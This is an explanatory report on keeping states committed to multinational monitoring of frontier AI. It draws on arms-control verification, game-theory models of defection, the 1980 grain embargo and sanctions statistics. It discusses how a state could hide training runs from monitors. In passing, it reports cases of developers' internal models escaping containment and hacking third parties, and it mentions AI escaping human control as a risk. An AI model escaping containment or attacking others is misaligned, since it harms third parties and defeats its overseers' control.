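# Keeping states committed to multinational monitoring of frontier AI

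## What states commit to when they agree to monitor frontier AI

Multinational monitoring of frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which a group of states would jointly monitor the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Frontier AI" means whichever systems are the most capable at a given time, and the projects that build them. The proposals borrow heavily from arms control, where rival states have counted one another's weapons and visited one another's factories since the Cold War. Most would have members report on their AI industries, admit inspectors and act together against anyone who breaks the rules. These duties would last for years and would be of little use to anyone unless the other members kept performing them.

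As of December 2026, no multinational body has the power to send inspectors into the data centres and laboratories where developers build frontier AI. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue. In September, more than 30 countries called for states to explore whether AI needs a new institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

### What members would monitor

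Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an international AI agreement into three parts: the rules that the parties accept, an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. In most proposals, these mechanisms start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive processors, usually called AI chips, that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from the research group Epoch AI's figures that the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of them to an owning company, but at least hundreds of thousands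 have no known owner.

A member state would therefore declare its chips and the data centres that house them, and account for new purchases and transfers. It would also have to account for how the chips are used. The drafters of these agreements worry most about large training runs, in which a developer creates a new model by running many chips together. They measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

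*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and not restrict smaller runs. It would also ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

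The limit on small clusters protects the outright ban much better than it protects the approval requirement. If each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that rate they would need about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could pass the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

The thresholds would also change, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues therefore let the parties revise them after the agreement takes effect. Some 2025 models were already over the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A state that joins such an agreement accepts a procedure for setting limits without knowing what the limits will be in ten years.

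Members might also examine finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes governments that want to test each other's systems, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. The government being tested could submit a different model from the one it uses, and the test could reveal either side's secrets to the other. Even an honest and secure test may miss the properties that matter, because the science of evaluating models is still immature.

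### Why a group of states might do it

The case for joint monitoring starts from governments' fear of falling behind. A government may accept that frontier AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or escape human control, and still refuse to restrain its own developers while a rival's developers continue. Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification could be crucial for this reason, and cite the history of arms control as evidence that even rival powers can cooperate when they share an extreme risk.

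Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. States also need each other for a more practical reason. The main firms in the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so no single government can follow a chip from the factory to the data centre without help.

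Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might manage with domestic regulation instead of joint monitoring, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and strong security around its models preserved its lead. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because the American and Chinese governments each seem to believe that they must outrun the other. He favours an international standards body as the realistic near-term step. Such a body would require less of its members than the draft treaty does, so they would have less to go back on later.

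### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information on what states and developers are doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement, and enforcement means acting to prevent, punish or reverse a breach. The distinction between monitoring and verification follows *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. For example, a camera above the server racks in a data centre is a means of monitoring. Inspectors who compare its footage with the operator's declared training runs are verifying. If the other members respond to a breach by stopping chip sales to the country concerned, they are enforcing the agreement.

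States can agree to report their activities without accepting verification, or accept verification without agreeing to collective enforcement. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, collects yearly reports on imports and exports of tanks, warships and other heavy weapons, but has no procedure for checking them. Other agreements provide for verification and leave punishment to individual members. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such an arrangement for AI, in which secure hardware added to AI chips would let each state show that it was following agreed norms. The hardware would not enforce those norms. A state that broke them would expect the others to retaliate by other means, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. This makes enforcement hard to separate from membership, because each state stays in the agreement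 for fear that the others will leave, and their leaving could end it.

Treaties with stronger powers can also stall when parties must decide how to respond to a breach. UNIDIR and VERTIC list responses ranging from diplomatic protest and the loss of treaty benefits to economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force. They also warn that parties sometimes fail to act on credible evidence of a breach, out of political expediency or because they cannot agree that it was intentional. Joining a monitoring scheme therefore does not commit a state to punish anyone unless the agreement provides for it, and even then the decision remains political.

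### Ad hoc, informal and formal arrangements

The three activities need some kind of organisation to run them, and the names for the available kinds are easy to confuse. *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers, Karlsrud and colleagues, 2023) defines an ad hoc coalition as an autonomous group, not an arm of an existing organisation, that its members set up at short notice for one particular task and intend to last for a limited time. One example is Task Force Takuba, a French-led force that a number of European Union countries chose to form outside the EU's own structures to fight insurgents in the Sahel. They ended it in 2022 after two years. According to Brosig (2022), in *Ad Hoc Coalitions in a Changing Global Order*, these coalitions appeal to governments because they let them keep control of their own troops and money and avoid slow collective decisions and long-term obligations.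 He says the time limit applies "at least initially", since a coalition may outlast its first schedule.

This definition does not depend on legal form. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal organisation as one in which high-level representatives of states meet repeatedly without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. The G20 group of large economies is informal but hardly ad hoc, because it has a broad agenda and no end date. Brosig lists the Multinational Joint Task Force against the Islamist group Boko Haram as an ad hoc coalition, although it has a mandate from the African Union.

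A formal organisation is based on a treaty and has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The best-known example in arms control is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. An AI inspectorate on that scale would need staff, premises and a budget that would remain in place if any one government lost interest.

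There is a theoretical argument for choosing a formal organisation over a looser arrangement. Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, report that even scholars who welcome looser arrangements consider them a poor choice when states are likely to defect and others would struggle to notice. Frontier AI looks like such a case. But the rules of formal organisations are very hard to change, often requiring consensus or a large supermajority, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months. A good compliance record is also weak evidence on its own that a formal agreement works, since the states that joined may be the ones that were already willing to comply (a selection effect).

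### How commitment fails

Backsliding is a state's retreat from cooperation that it had earlier promised. It does not always involve leaving, and an AI regime could suffer it in at least six ways:

- Declared withdrawal, in which a member makes a legal exit, as the United Kingdom did from the European Union.
- Expiry without renewal. American and Russian rights to inspect each other's sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) records, although this was a planned end and satellites continued to collect data.
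- Unpaid dues: a large contributor to an AI inspectorate might keep its seat and stop paying, so that inspectors visit fewer data centres.
- Refused access. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty lets a state turn down a short-notice "challenge" inspection within two hours, if it gives reasonable assurances about the site; under many other treaties a refusal may itself count as a violation.
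- Secret breach, which the United States alleged against North Korea in 1993, using satellite images to argue that the country was violating its nuclear commitments.
- Membership in name only. By the early 2000s 147 states had reported to the UN arms register at least once, but key states in the Middle East never had. (Reporting is voluntary, so they broke no promise.)

These failures give the other members very different amounts of warning. A state that withdraws openly may have to give notice before its exit takes effect. Whether the notice period is long enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after leaving or cheating, to build what the agreement forbids. For AI, breakout time could be short. At the optimistic rate assumed above, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. A state that kept its chips and expelled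 the inspectors would need time to prepare data and software, but it would not have to build a factory first.

A state that secretly breaches the agreement gives the other members no notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reasonably expects that members would know about the large clusters, but that a cheating state might run small, unmonitored data centres and develop better training methods there. Their small scale is somewhat reassuring today, but becomes less so as those methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of the system to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

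Unpaid dues and empty membership are slower and easier to see, but they rarely force the other members to respond at a particular moment. Open exits do, and they can also cause contagion, in which one member's exit makes others more likely to leave.

### Watching outsiders and watching one another

How much damage a state does by leaving a regime depends partly on whom the members are watching. In an outward-facing regime, members act together on a target outside the group, usually through sanctions. The UN's treatment of Iraq is an extreme example. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles, and backed the order with inspectors, sanctions and the authorisation of force.

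In a mutual regime the members inspect one another. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The CFE Treaty of 1990 extended mutual inspection to 22 states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In the first 120 days, each state had to accept visits equal to 20 per cent of the number of its military units and sites.

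States that agree to monitor each other need not send their own officials as inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other directly 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the two-party rate. They attribute the difference partly to logistics, since hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and partly to politics, since governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as an opponent's propaganda. Still, less than half of the multi-party cases used institutional inspectors, so an AI agreement among many states would not automatically produce a central inspectorate.

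Evidence on how long states stay in sanctions coalitions is, unless adjusted, a poor guide to how long they will tolerate inspectors. Members of a sanctions coalition give up trade and learn little about their partners' weapons. If one quits, the pressure on the target eases, but the other members have no new reason to fear the state that left. Members of an inspection regime give up secrecy in exchange for information about their rivals. When one quits, the others lose that information about it and must decide whether to keep restraining themselves.

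An AI regime would probably require members both to accept inspection and to restrict what outsiders can do. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that verification does not legally bind states that have not joined. If members inspected only each other, outsiders could still build what members had given up. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would check each other's compliance, and the coalition would also withhold AI chips and the means to make them from outsiders, apply sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. A member could meet one duty and break the other. It might admit every inspector but let its companies sell chips to a state that has not joined, or enforce export controls strictly but keep one data centre closed to inspectors.

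## Why participants leave after the first phase

After governments negotiate an agreement, they must keep deciding whether to honour it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models bargaining and enforcement as two linked problems. In the bargaining phase, states choose among several deals that all of them would prefer to no deal, but they disagree about which is best. In the enforcement phase, each state has a short-run incentive to break the chosen deal while the others keep it. Fearon argues that almost every international issue involves both problems, in that order, whereas earlier scholars had sorted issues into those that require coordination and those that tempt states to cheat.

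In one model, bargaining is a war of attrition. Two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, both lose out while there is no agreement, and whichever concedes first gets the worse terms. How long they hold out depends on the shadow of the future, the weight that governments give to later payoffs. Caring more about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, because a state that breaks it has more to lose, but harder to reach, because states value better long-term terms more and mind delay less.

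In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and both governments discount future payoffs by 10 per cent a year. Even in the least efficient outcome the model allows, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discounted the future by only 2 per cent a year, they would, by the same formula, agree within a year 18 per cent of the time, and the average wait would rise from one year to five.

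A coalition's quick formation is poor evidence of its members' commitment. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they expect a deal to matter only briefly. He also predicts that governments will sometimes sign vague commitments they do not expect anyone to enforce. Every clause of a lasting limit on frontier AI would matter for a long time, so serious negotiations would probably be slow.

Some treaty experts doubt that the enforcement phase matters so much. Fearon cites Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who thought that scholars greatly exaggerated the fear of deliberate cheating. He also cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little such fear in the economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit. Fearon replies that governments rarely bargain seriously unless they already think they can enforce the result. The negotiations available for study therefore leave out many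 cases in which fear of cheating stopped states from trying. This selection effect is a reason for caution about AI, since nobody has yet shown that states could enforce strict limits on it.

### When staying stops paying

Fearon models the enforcement phase as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states choose whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it). Defecting pays more in that round whatever the other state does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Four quantities decide whether a state stays:

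- T, the "temptation", is its payoff in a round when it defects and the other state cooperates.
- R, the "reward", is its payoff when both cooperate.
- P, the "punishment", is its payoff when both defect.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round's payoffs compared with this round's. If δ is 0.7, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 7 today.

Fearon assumes that once either state defects, both defect for ever, a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. A state that keeps cooperating then receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that defects receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good as defecting when

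δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from defecting. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. The larger the immediate gain relative to the later losses, the more a state must care about the future to stay.

Suppose that T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a state with δ = 0.7 joins and stays. To that state, staying is worth 10 and defecting about 7.3. If T later rises to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Staying is still worth 10, but defecting is now worth about 11.3, so the state leaves. It may have joined in good faith and may care about the future as much as ever, but defecting became worth more than staying once T passed about 7.7. In an AI agreement, T would rise if more capable systems brought larger military or commercial advantages, or if better training methods let a defector build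 them sooner.

Cooperation ends earlier if the states foresee this growth. Suppose both know that T will pass 7.7 in year four and that both will then defect. Neither can gain anything in year four by cooperating in year three, so both defect in year three. The same reasoning applies to year two, and then to year one. Fearon thinks this argument has little practical importance because it fails under small changes, such as uncertainty about the final date.

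A weaker version of the problem remains under uncertainty. Suppose that each year there is a probability q that T jumps from 5 to 9 for both states and ends their cooperation. The effective weight on future cooperation falls from δ to δ(1 − q), which must still be at least 0.5. States with δ = 0.7 would therefore defect while T was still 5 if q exceeded about 29 per cent, because they would no longer expect the agreement to last.

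The terms agreed in the bargaining phase also affect whether a state stays. If one state accepts a worse deal, so that its R is 2 instead of 3, its threshold is already 0.75 with T = 5, and it will not stay. Fearon points out that weaker states tolerate unequal deals better because they suffer more without a deal. If this state's P were −1, its threshold would return to 0.5.

Faster detection also helps. In Fearon's model, a round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice a defection and respond. A weight of 0.7 over one year equals about 0.84 over six months, which is above the 0.75 threshold. Halving the response time would therefore keep the state in the agreement even with T at 9, assuming monitoring is error-free.

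### How one exit can cause others

When there are more than two members, each state's decision also depends on how many others stay. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, studied how states persuade one another to join economic sanctions. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, adopts her explanation of contagion, in which taking part becomes more worthwhile for each state as the number of participants grows and less worthwhile as it shrinks.

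The effect of a departure depends on which state leaves, as an invented example with six states illustrates. State A stays whatever happens. B stays only if at least one other state does, C needs two others, D three, E four and F five. With all six inside, each state has five partners, so all of them stay. If F leaves, each remaining state has four partners, which is enough even for E, so the other five stay.

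If C leaves instead, F also has four partners but needs five, so it leaves. E then has three partners but needs four, so it leaves too. D then has two partners but needs three, so it also leaves, and only A and B remain.

| First to leave | Who follows | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| F | Nobody | A, B, C, D, E |
| E | F | A, B, C, D |
| D | F, E | A, B, C |
| C | F, E, D | A, B |
| B | F, E, D, C | A |

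The more committed a state is, the more damage it does by leaving. The most reluctant member does the least, since no other state was relying on it. If every threshold above zero fell by one, C could leave without causing other states to follow, because even F would need only four partners. This margin covers one departure, but if C and D both left, F and then E would follow.

The same thresholds could have produced a fast and impressive start. A joins alone, B joins because A has, and the others follow until all six are members. Drezner warns that a large sanctions coalition can form this way even when each state's support is "wafer-thin".

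He also describes an opposing force. The more states refuse to trade with a target, the more a single defector can earn by trading with it, and the harder it is for members to watch everyone. As membership grows, one state can therefore have more reason to stay while another has more to gain by leaving. An AI agreement could have both effects, because restraint by five states would make the sixth safer but also give it a bigger lead if it defected.

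### The grain embargo of 1980

On 4 January 1980, eight days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter suspended most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Soviet buyers had permission to buy 25 million tonnes after a disastrous harvest. The embargo withheld 17 million tonnes of this, leaving the 8 million a year to which a five-year trade agreement entitled them. Carter's officials hoped that a shortage of animal feed would reduce Soviet meat production.

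American officials needed the help of the other large exporters, whom they had barely consulted. On 12 January they met representatives of Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The CIA's *USSR* (1981), an intelligence assessment, reports that none of the exporters agreed to cut their sales. They promised only not to replace the missing American grain. In return, the United States promised not to increase sales in their traditional markets. When American officials later asked for specific ceilings, the exporters would offer only "traditional or historic levels", which came to mean sales as high as in any previous year, or higher. The parties had agreed in just over a week to terms so loose that hardly anyone could be accused of breaking them.

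Accounts differ on whether Argentina ever joined. According to Drezner, it signed the pledge reluctantly, believing that the others all favoured sanctions. A few days later, Soviet buyers offered 25 per cent above the market price, and the Argentine agriculture minister announced that his country would not take part. But *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, by the agricultural economist Cochrane (1980), records that Argentina dissented at the meeting itself. A US International Trade Commission study, *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), also states that Argentina did not agree to limit its sales.

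A State Department briefing paper in *Cabinet Meeting on Grain Embargo* (Gates, 1981) partly reconciles these accounts. Gates, a CIA officer, attached it to a note for the agency's director. It says that Argentina publicly rejected cooperation, gave the Americans confidential assurances about a limit, and then exceeded that limit. If so, Argentina did break a promise, though a private one. In 1980 it signed a five-year agreement to supply the Soviet Union with at least 4.5 million tonnes of coarse grains and soybeans a year.

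By the summer the remaining exporters were setting conditions much like those in the six-state example. In June Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him in *Grain Sales to the USSR* (1980) that Australia and the European Community would hold their sales at that year's level if other exporters did the same. Brzezinski called Canada the key to the others' cooperation, but Canada seemed unwilling to accept any limit. Carter wrote to Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, asking him to cap Canadian exports at 3.8 million tonnes, but in November Canada decided to sell record amounts.

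According to CIA figures for the twelve months to September 1980, Argentina, Australia and Canada each sold the Soviet Union more grain than the agency had expected without an embargo, despite the pledges. Argentina sold 6 million tonnes instead of 3 million, Australia 4.4 million instead of 3 million, and Canada 4.3 million instead of 2.4 million.

In Drezner's account of the embargo's collapse, Argentina's success encouraged first Australia and then Canada to relax their restraint. The conditional offers in Brzezinski's memorandum support him, but the exporters had other reasons too. Canadian officials considered the embargo ineffective and burdensome, and farmers were pressing all the governments. The United States then signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia regarded as a breach of the American promise about their markets. The collapse was also incomplete, since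 in early 1981 Australia and the European Community were still holding to the previous year's level while waiting to see what the new American president, Ronald Reagan, would do.

Lipovsky and colleagues traced where the Soviet Union bought its wheat and coarse grains in each trading year, which ran from July to June:

| Year | Soviet imports (million tonnes) | US share | Argentine share |
|---|---|---|---|
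| 1978/79 | 15.1 | 74% | 9% |
| 1979/80 | 30.4 | 50% | 17% |
| 1980/81 | 34.0 | 24% | 33% |
| 1981/82 | 45.0 | 34% | 30% |
| 1982/83 | 32.0 | 19% | 30% |

The embargo had more effect in its first months than the record Soviet imports of 1979/80 suggest, because more than half of that year's grain had arrived before January. Cochrane reports that the Soviet Union imported 14.6 million tonnes over the next six months, against an expected 20.6 million. American deliveries were 12 million tonnes lower than expected, and other suppliers made up half the difference. Soviet meat production fell by 3 per cent in 1980, although the poor harvest would have hurt it anyway. In the second year, other exporters sold so much that the CIA expected crowded ports to limit Soviet imports more than any shortage of sellers.

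Most of the replacement grain came from governments that sold it openly, so secrecy had little to do with the embargo's failure. The exporters, including Argentina, knew about one another's sales because they met regularly to exchange data on sales and shipments. CIA's *Grain Embargoes* (1982) estimates that only about 500,000 tonnes of American grain reached the Soviet Union through third countries.

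American support also weakened. The government tried to protect farmers and traders by buying about $2.4 billion of export contracts that could not be fulfilled and nearly $1 billion of grain, according to *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. But according to Cochrane, public opinion, which was favourable at first, began to turn in early spring, especially in the Midwest.

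Reagan had criticised the embargo during his election campaign. In January 1981 Carter's outgoing administration extended it for another year, which NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. extends embargo* describes as a "last gasp", since Reagan could reverse the decision as soon as he took office. One advantage of lifting the embargo, according to the State Department's February paper, was that the United States could "wind down Allied embargo cooperation before it collapses". In his notes for the same meeting, Gates warned that Arab states and Pakistan would doubt American staying power. Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan.

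American exporters did not recover their old position. After the embargo ended, Soviet buyers ordered up to 700,000 tonnes more from Argentina, according to *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, a news report from the weeks that followed. Congress also made another embargo harder to impose. A 1981 law required the government to compensate farmers if it singled out a country for an agricultural embargo, and a 1983 amendment generally barred presidents from stopping deliveries due within 270 days under existing contracts.

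### Pressures that build with time

Argentina's agreement with the Soviet Union was one of several pressures that pushed governments away from the embargo. Some of the others would be stronger in an AI agreement.

One reason participants leave is pressure from domestic lobbies. Drezner expects industries that trade with the target to object first and then find allies among other exporters. As months pass without a result, they can argue that the measure has failed. Smuggling also gives governments a reason to give up, because legalising the trade brings it back under state control.

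This pressure would probably be stronger for AI. Farmers lost sales of a crop whose value was fairly predictable, while AI developers would give up products that could become more valuable every year. The US government could buy farmers' grain, but compensating developers for systems they were not allowed to build would cost far more, and the amount would be hard to calculate. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued in 2026 that economic and geopolitical pressures were already making time the scarcest resource in efforts to keep AI under control.

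Governments also change. A new leader is less embarrassed to reverse a policy than the leader who adopted it, and may have promised to do so, as Reagan did with the grain embargo. The embargo faced one presidential election and ended three months after Reagan took office. An AI agreement would face the same risk more often. If it lasted ten years, it would span at least two US presidential elections, as well as changes of government elsewhere.

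Participants can also leave because their alarm fades. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a story common among people who work on AI safety, in which the American government suddenly "wakes up" to an existential risk and an ambitious treaty becomes politically possible. An agreement reached at such a moment would depend on an unusual level of concern.

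For AI, this pressure might be weaker at first, because new incidents could renew concern. The Center for American Progress mentions recent cases in which developers' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. The pressure could grow over time if the agreement prevented serious accidents, because voters and ministers might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

Members could threaten to punish anyone who leaves, but Drezner doubts that such threats work in a sanctions coalition. Its members gain from making the threat, but once a partner has left, they lose more trade by punishing it and do not undo the exit. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem.

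In an AI agreement, some threats against states that leave would be easier to believe. If a major power left, its rivals would probably resume large training runs willingly, though that would end the agreement. Members might also stop selling chips to the state that left. They would have a continuing reason to do so, because each chip withheld would slow a dangerous competitor. This would be a serious punishment for a country that imports its chips, but a much milder one for a country that can make its own.

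The calculation assumes that the others can still punish a state after it defects. An essay in Lawfare, which covers national security law, reports that participants in the AI race believe the winner will "rule the world". The essay calls the race misguided, partly because coming second could mean annihilation. But a government that shared the participants' belief might expect to gain a permanent military advantage before anyone could respond, whereas grain offered Argentina no comparable gain. For that government, T would be far more than one good year, and the punishment payoff, P, might never arrive.

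Whether governments defect depends largely on whether they think they could control the AI they built. If they expected an advanced system to escape their control and harm them, the payoff from defecting (T) would be lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and they would have no reason to defect even if no other state tried to stop them. But if governments disagree about this risk, a single government confident of keeping control is enough to start a race.

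Finally, a target that expects a coalition to fall apart has little reason to concede and may decide to wait. The Soviet Union could draw down its grain stocks and pay premium prices while it waited. *Grain Embargoes* concludes that more gets through an embargo the longer it lasts.

Waiting should be a weaker strategy against AI controls in the short term, because a state that cannot buy advanced chips has few other suppliers. It becomes more promising over several years if the state develops its own chip industry or learns to train capable models with less compute. Member states could also wait, keeping their research teams together for when the agreement ends. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. If that is right, inspection would discourage secret breaches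 by members, but a dissatisfied government could still obey the rules while preparing to leave.

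## What sanctions and military coalitions show

Drezner's account of the grain embargo illustrates his broader claim that states cooperating outside an international organisation tend to go back on their promises, and that an organisation's support can prevent this. If he is right, governments that want to monitor frontier AI together should focus less on signing up many members quickly and more on giving them an organisation to belong to. His evidence comes from economic sanctions, where researchers have more than a hundred cases to compare. Military coalitions offer a more direct test, because governments usually announce when they are withdrawing troops.

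### The puzzle of multilateral sanctions

Drezner counted at least four statistical studies in which the successful sanctions had the least international cooperation, and knew of no test with a significant result in the other direction. Yet most writers on sanctions had assumed that a government needs partners to make them work, since a target can often replace what one country refuses to sell. American governments had also spent heavily on recruiting partners. For instance, the United States forgave large debts to win and enforce UN sanctions against Iraq after 1990.

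Drezner looked for an explanation in a data set on sanctions from 1914 to 1990 that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled. It has four grades for the help that the leading state received from others. His main test covers 110 observations. Nobody cooperated with the leading state in 61, and cooperation was minor in 24, modest in 15 and significant in 10. He checked these grades against trade figures. The sanctioning states accounted for 18 per cent of the target's trade at the lowest grade and 56 per cent at the highest.

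Drezner then compared three explanations. One is that states recruit partners mainly for disputes in which the target was never going to give way. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran in 1984 and spent years gathering support for them, but Iran would not change policies it considered a core matter of sovereignty. If this were the general pattern, cooperation should be greater in disputes over territory or between hostile states, and sanctions with more cooperation should last longer. He found no significant link between cooperation and any of these factors.

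Another possibility is that partners make compromise harder. A leading state can unite a coalition by appealing to a principle that everyone accepts, but members who joined to defend that principle cannot easily accept a partial concession. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two strategic islands, and the coalition had to refuse because it had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty. If this explanation is right, organisations should back sanctions more often when a state's sovereignty is at stake, and those sanctions should last longer. Drezner found a weak, statistically insignificant link between sovereignty being at stake and organisational backing, and no link with duration.

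The remaining explanation was enforcement, which can fail either because members cannot stop smugglers or because governments themselves resume trade. Drezner tested these possibilities by comparing what sanctions cost the target. The average cost rose from 1.0 per cent of the target's gross national product where nobody else cooperated to 3.6 per cent at the highest level of cooperation. Coalitions at that level without an organisation's support still imposed costs of 3.3 per cent. If smuggling were the main problem, extra partners outside an organisation should have added little to the target's costs, so Drezner concluded that the trouble was governments resuming trade and the target expecting them to.

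### How much difference an organisation made

Drezner graded each target's concessions from 0 (none) to 4 (complete acquiescence to a major demand). He analysed them with an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked grades. The model combines the influences on each case into an index, and the higher the index, the likelier a large concession. The part of the index that concerns cooperation is

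index = −0.594C − 1.396S + 0.915CS.

Here C is the level of cooperation, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). S is 1 if an international organisation called for, approved or enforced the sanctions, and 0 otherwise. The last term allows cooperation to have a different effect when an organisation is involved. The formula gives these scores:

| Cooperation with the leading state | Without an organisation's backing | With backing |
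|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −0.594 | −1.075 |
| 2 (minor) | −1.188 | −0.754 |
| 3 (modest) | −1.782 | −0.433 |
| 4 (significant) | −2.376 | −0.112 |

A state acting alone scores −0.594. Without an organisation's backing, the score falls with each level of cooperation, down to −2.376 for the largest ad hoc coalitions. With backing, it rises at each level and reaches −0.112. Backed cooperation scores higher than ad hoc cooperation from the second level up, but higher than acting alone only from the third.

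If a state acting alone had an even chance of winning a particular concession, a coalition at the highest level of cooperation would, all else being equal, have about a 4 per cent chance without an organisation and about a 69 per cent chance with one. Drezner concludes that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one".

The 4 per cent figure exaggerates the harm that ad hoc partners do, because the model holds the target's costs constant, while partners help largely by raising them. In a separate test, Drezner found that each level of cooperation added about 0.7 per cent of national product to the target's costs. Each extra 1 per cent in costs raised the index by about 0.2. Including this indirect benefit would raise the ad hoc coalition's chance to about 9 per cent, still far below the lone state's.

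### Three ways to prevent backsliding

Drezner thinks an organisation can prevent backsliding in three ways. One is to channel side payments to wavering members, which makes staying worth more to them. His example is the money that went to Jordan, Turkey and other neighbours of Iraq that were enforcing the sanctions against it.

An organisation can also reassure its members about one another. Governments that meet regularly and share information can see that their partners are still keeping their promises, so they have less reason to leave early for fear that everyone else is about to. This mechanism is the most relevant to AI, because an inspectorate would mainly provide information about whether other members were complying.

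The third mechanism is cover against domestic pressure. During the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because its political parties had potentially embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents in Japan. Drezner cites the scholar Jennifer Lind, who argued that confronting this association would do a Japanese government much less damage at home than offending the UN would. A UN decision would therefore have made sanctions easier for Japanese leaders to defend.

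Drezner's list does not include punishment, but he does argue that members of an organisation who backslide damage their reputation and weaken a body that they value for other reasons. A state that deserts an ad hoc coalition affects only that coalition. By this reasoning, states would lose less by backsliding on their commitments to an AI inspectorate if inspection were the only thing they got from it.

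Drezner gives NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia as his example of a coalition that held. The alliance stayed together for three months despite domestic pressure in Greece and Italy to pull out. But Drezner also quotes a senior Yugoslav official who admitted that his government had expected NATO to split weeks earlier. NATO kept its members in line but hadn't convinced Yugoslavia that it would, so Yugoslavia still tried to wait it out.

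### How well the evidence supports the claim

Drezner measured what the targets of sanctions conceded, not which states stayed in the coalition. Cooperation scores in the data set reflect what states promised at the start, so a coalition that lost half its members within a year gets the same score as one that kept them all. Because ad hoc coalitions won small concessions, he infers that they were fragile.

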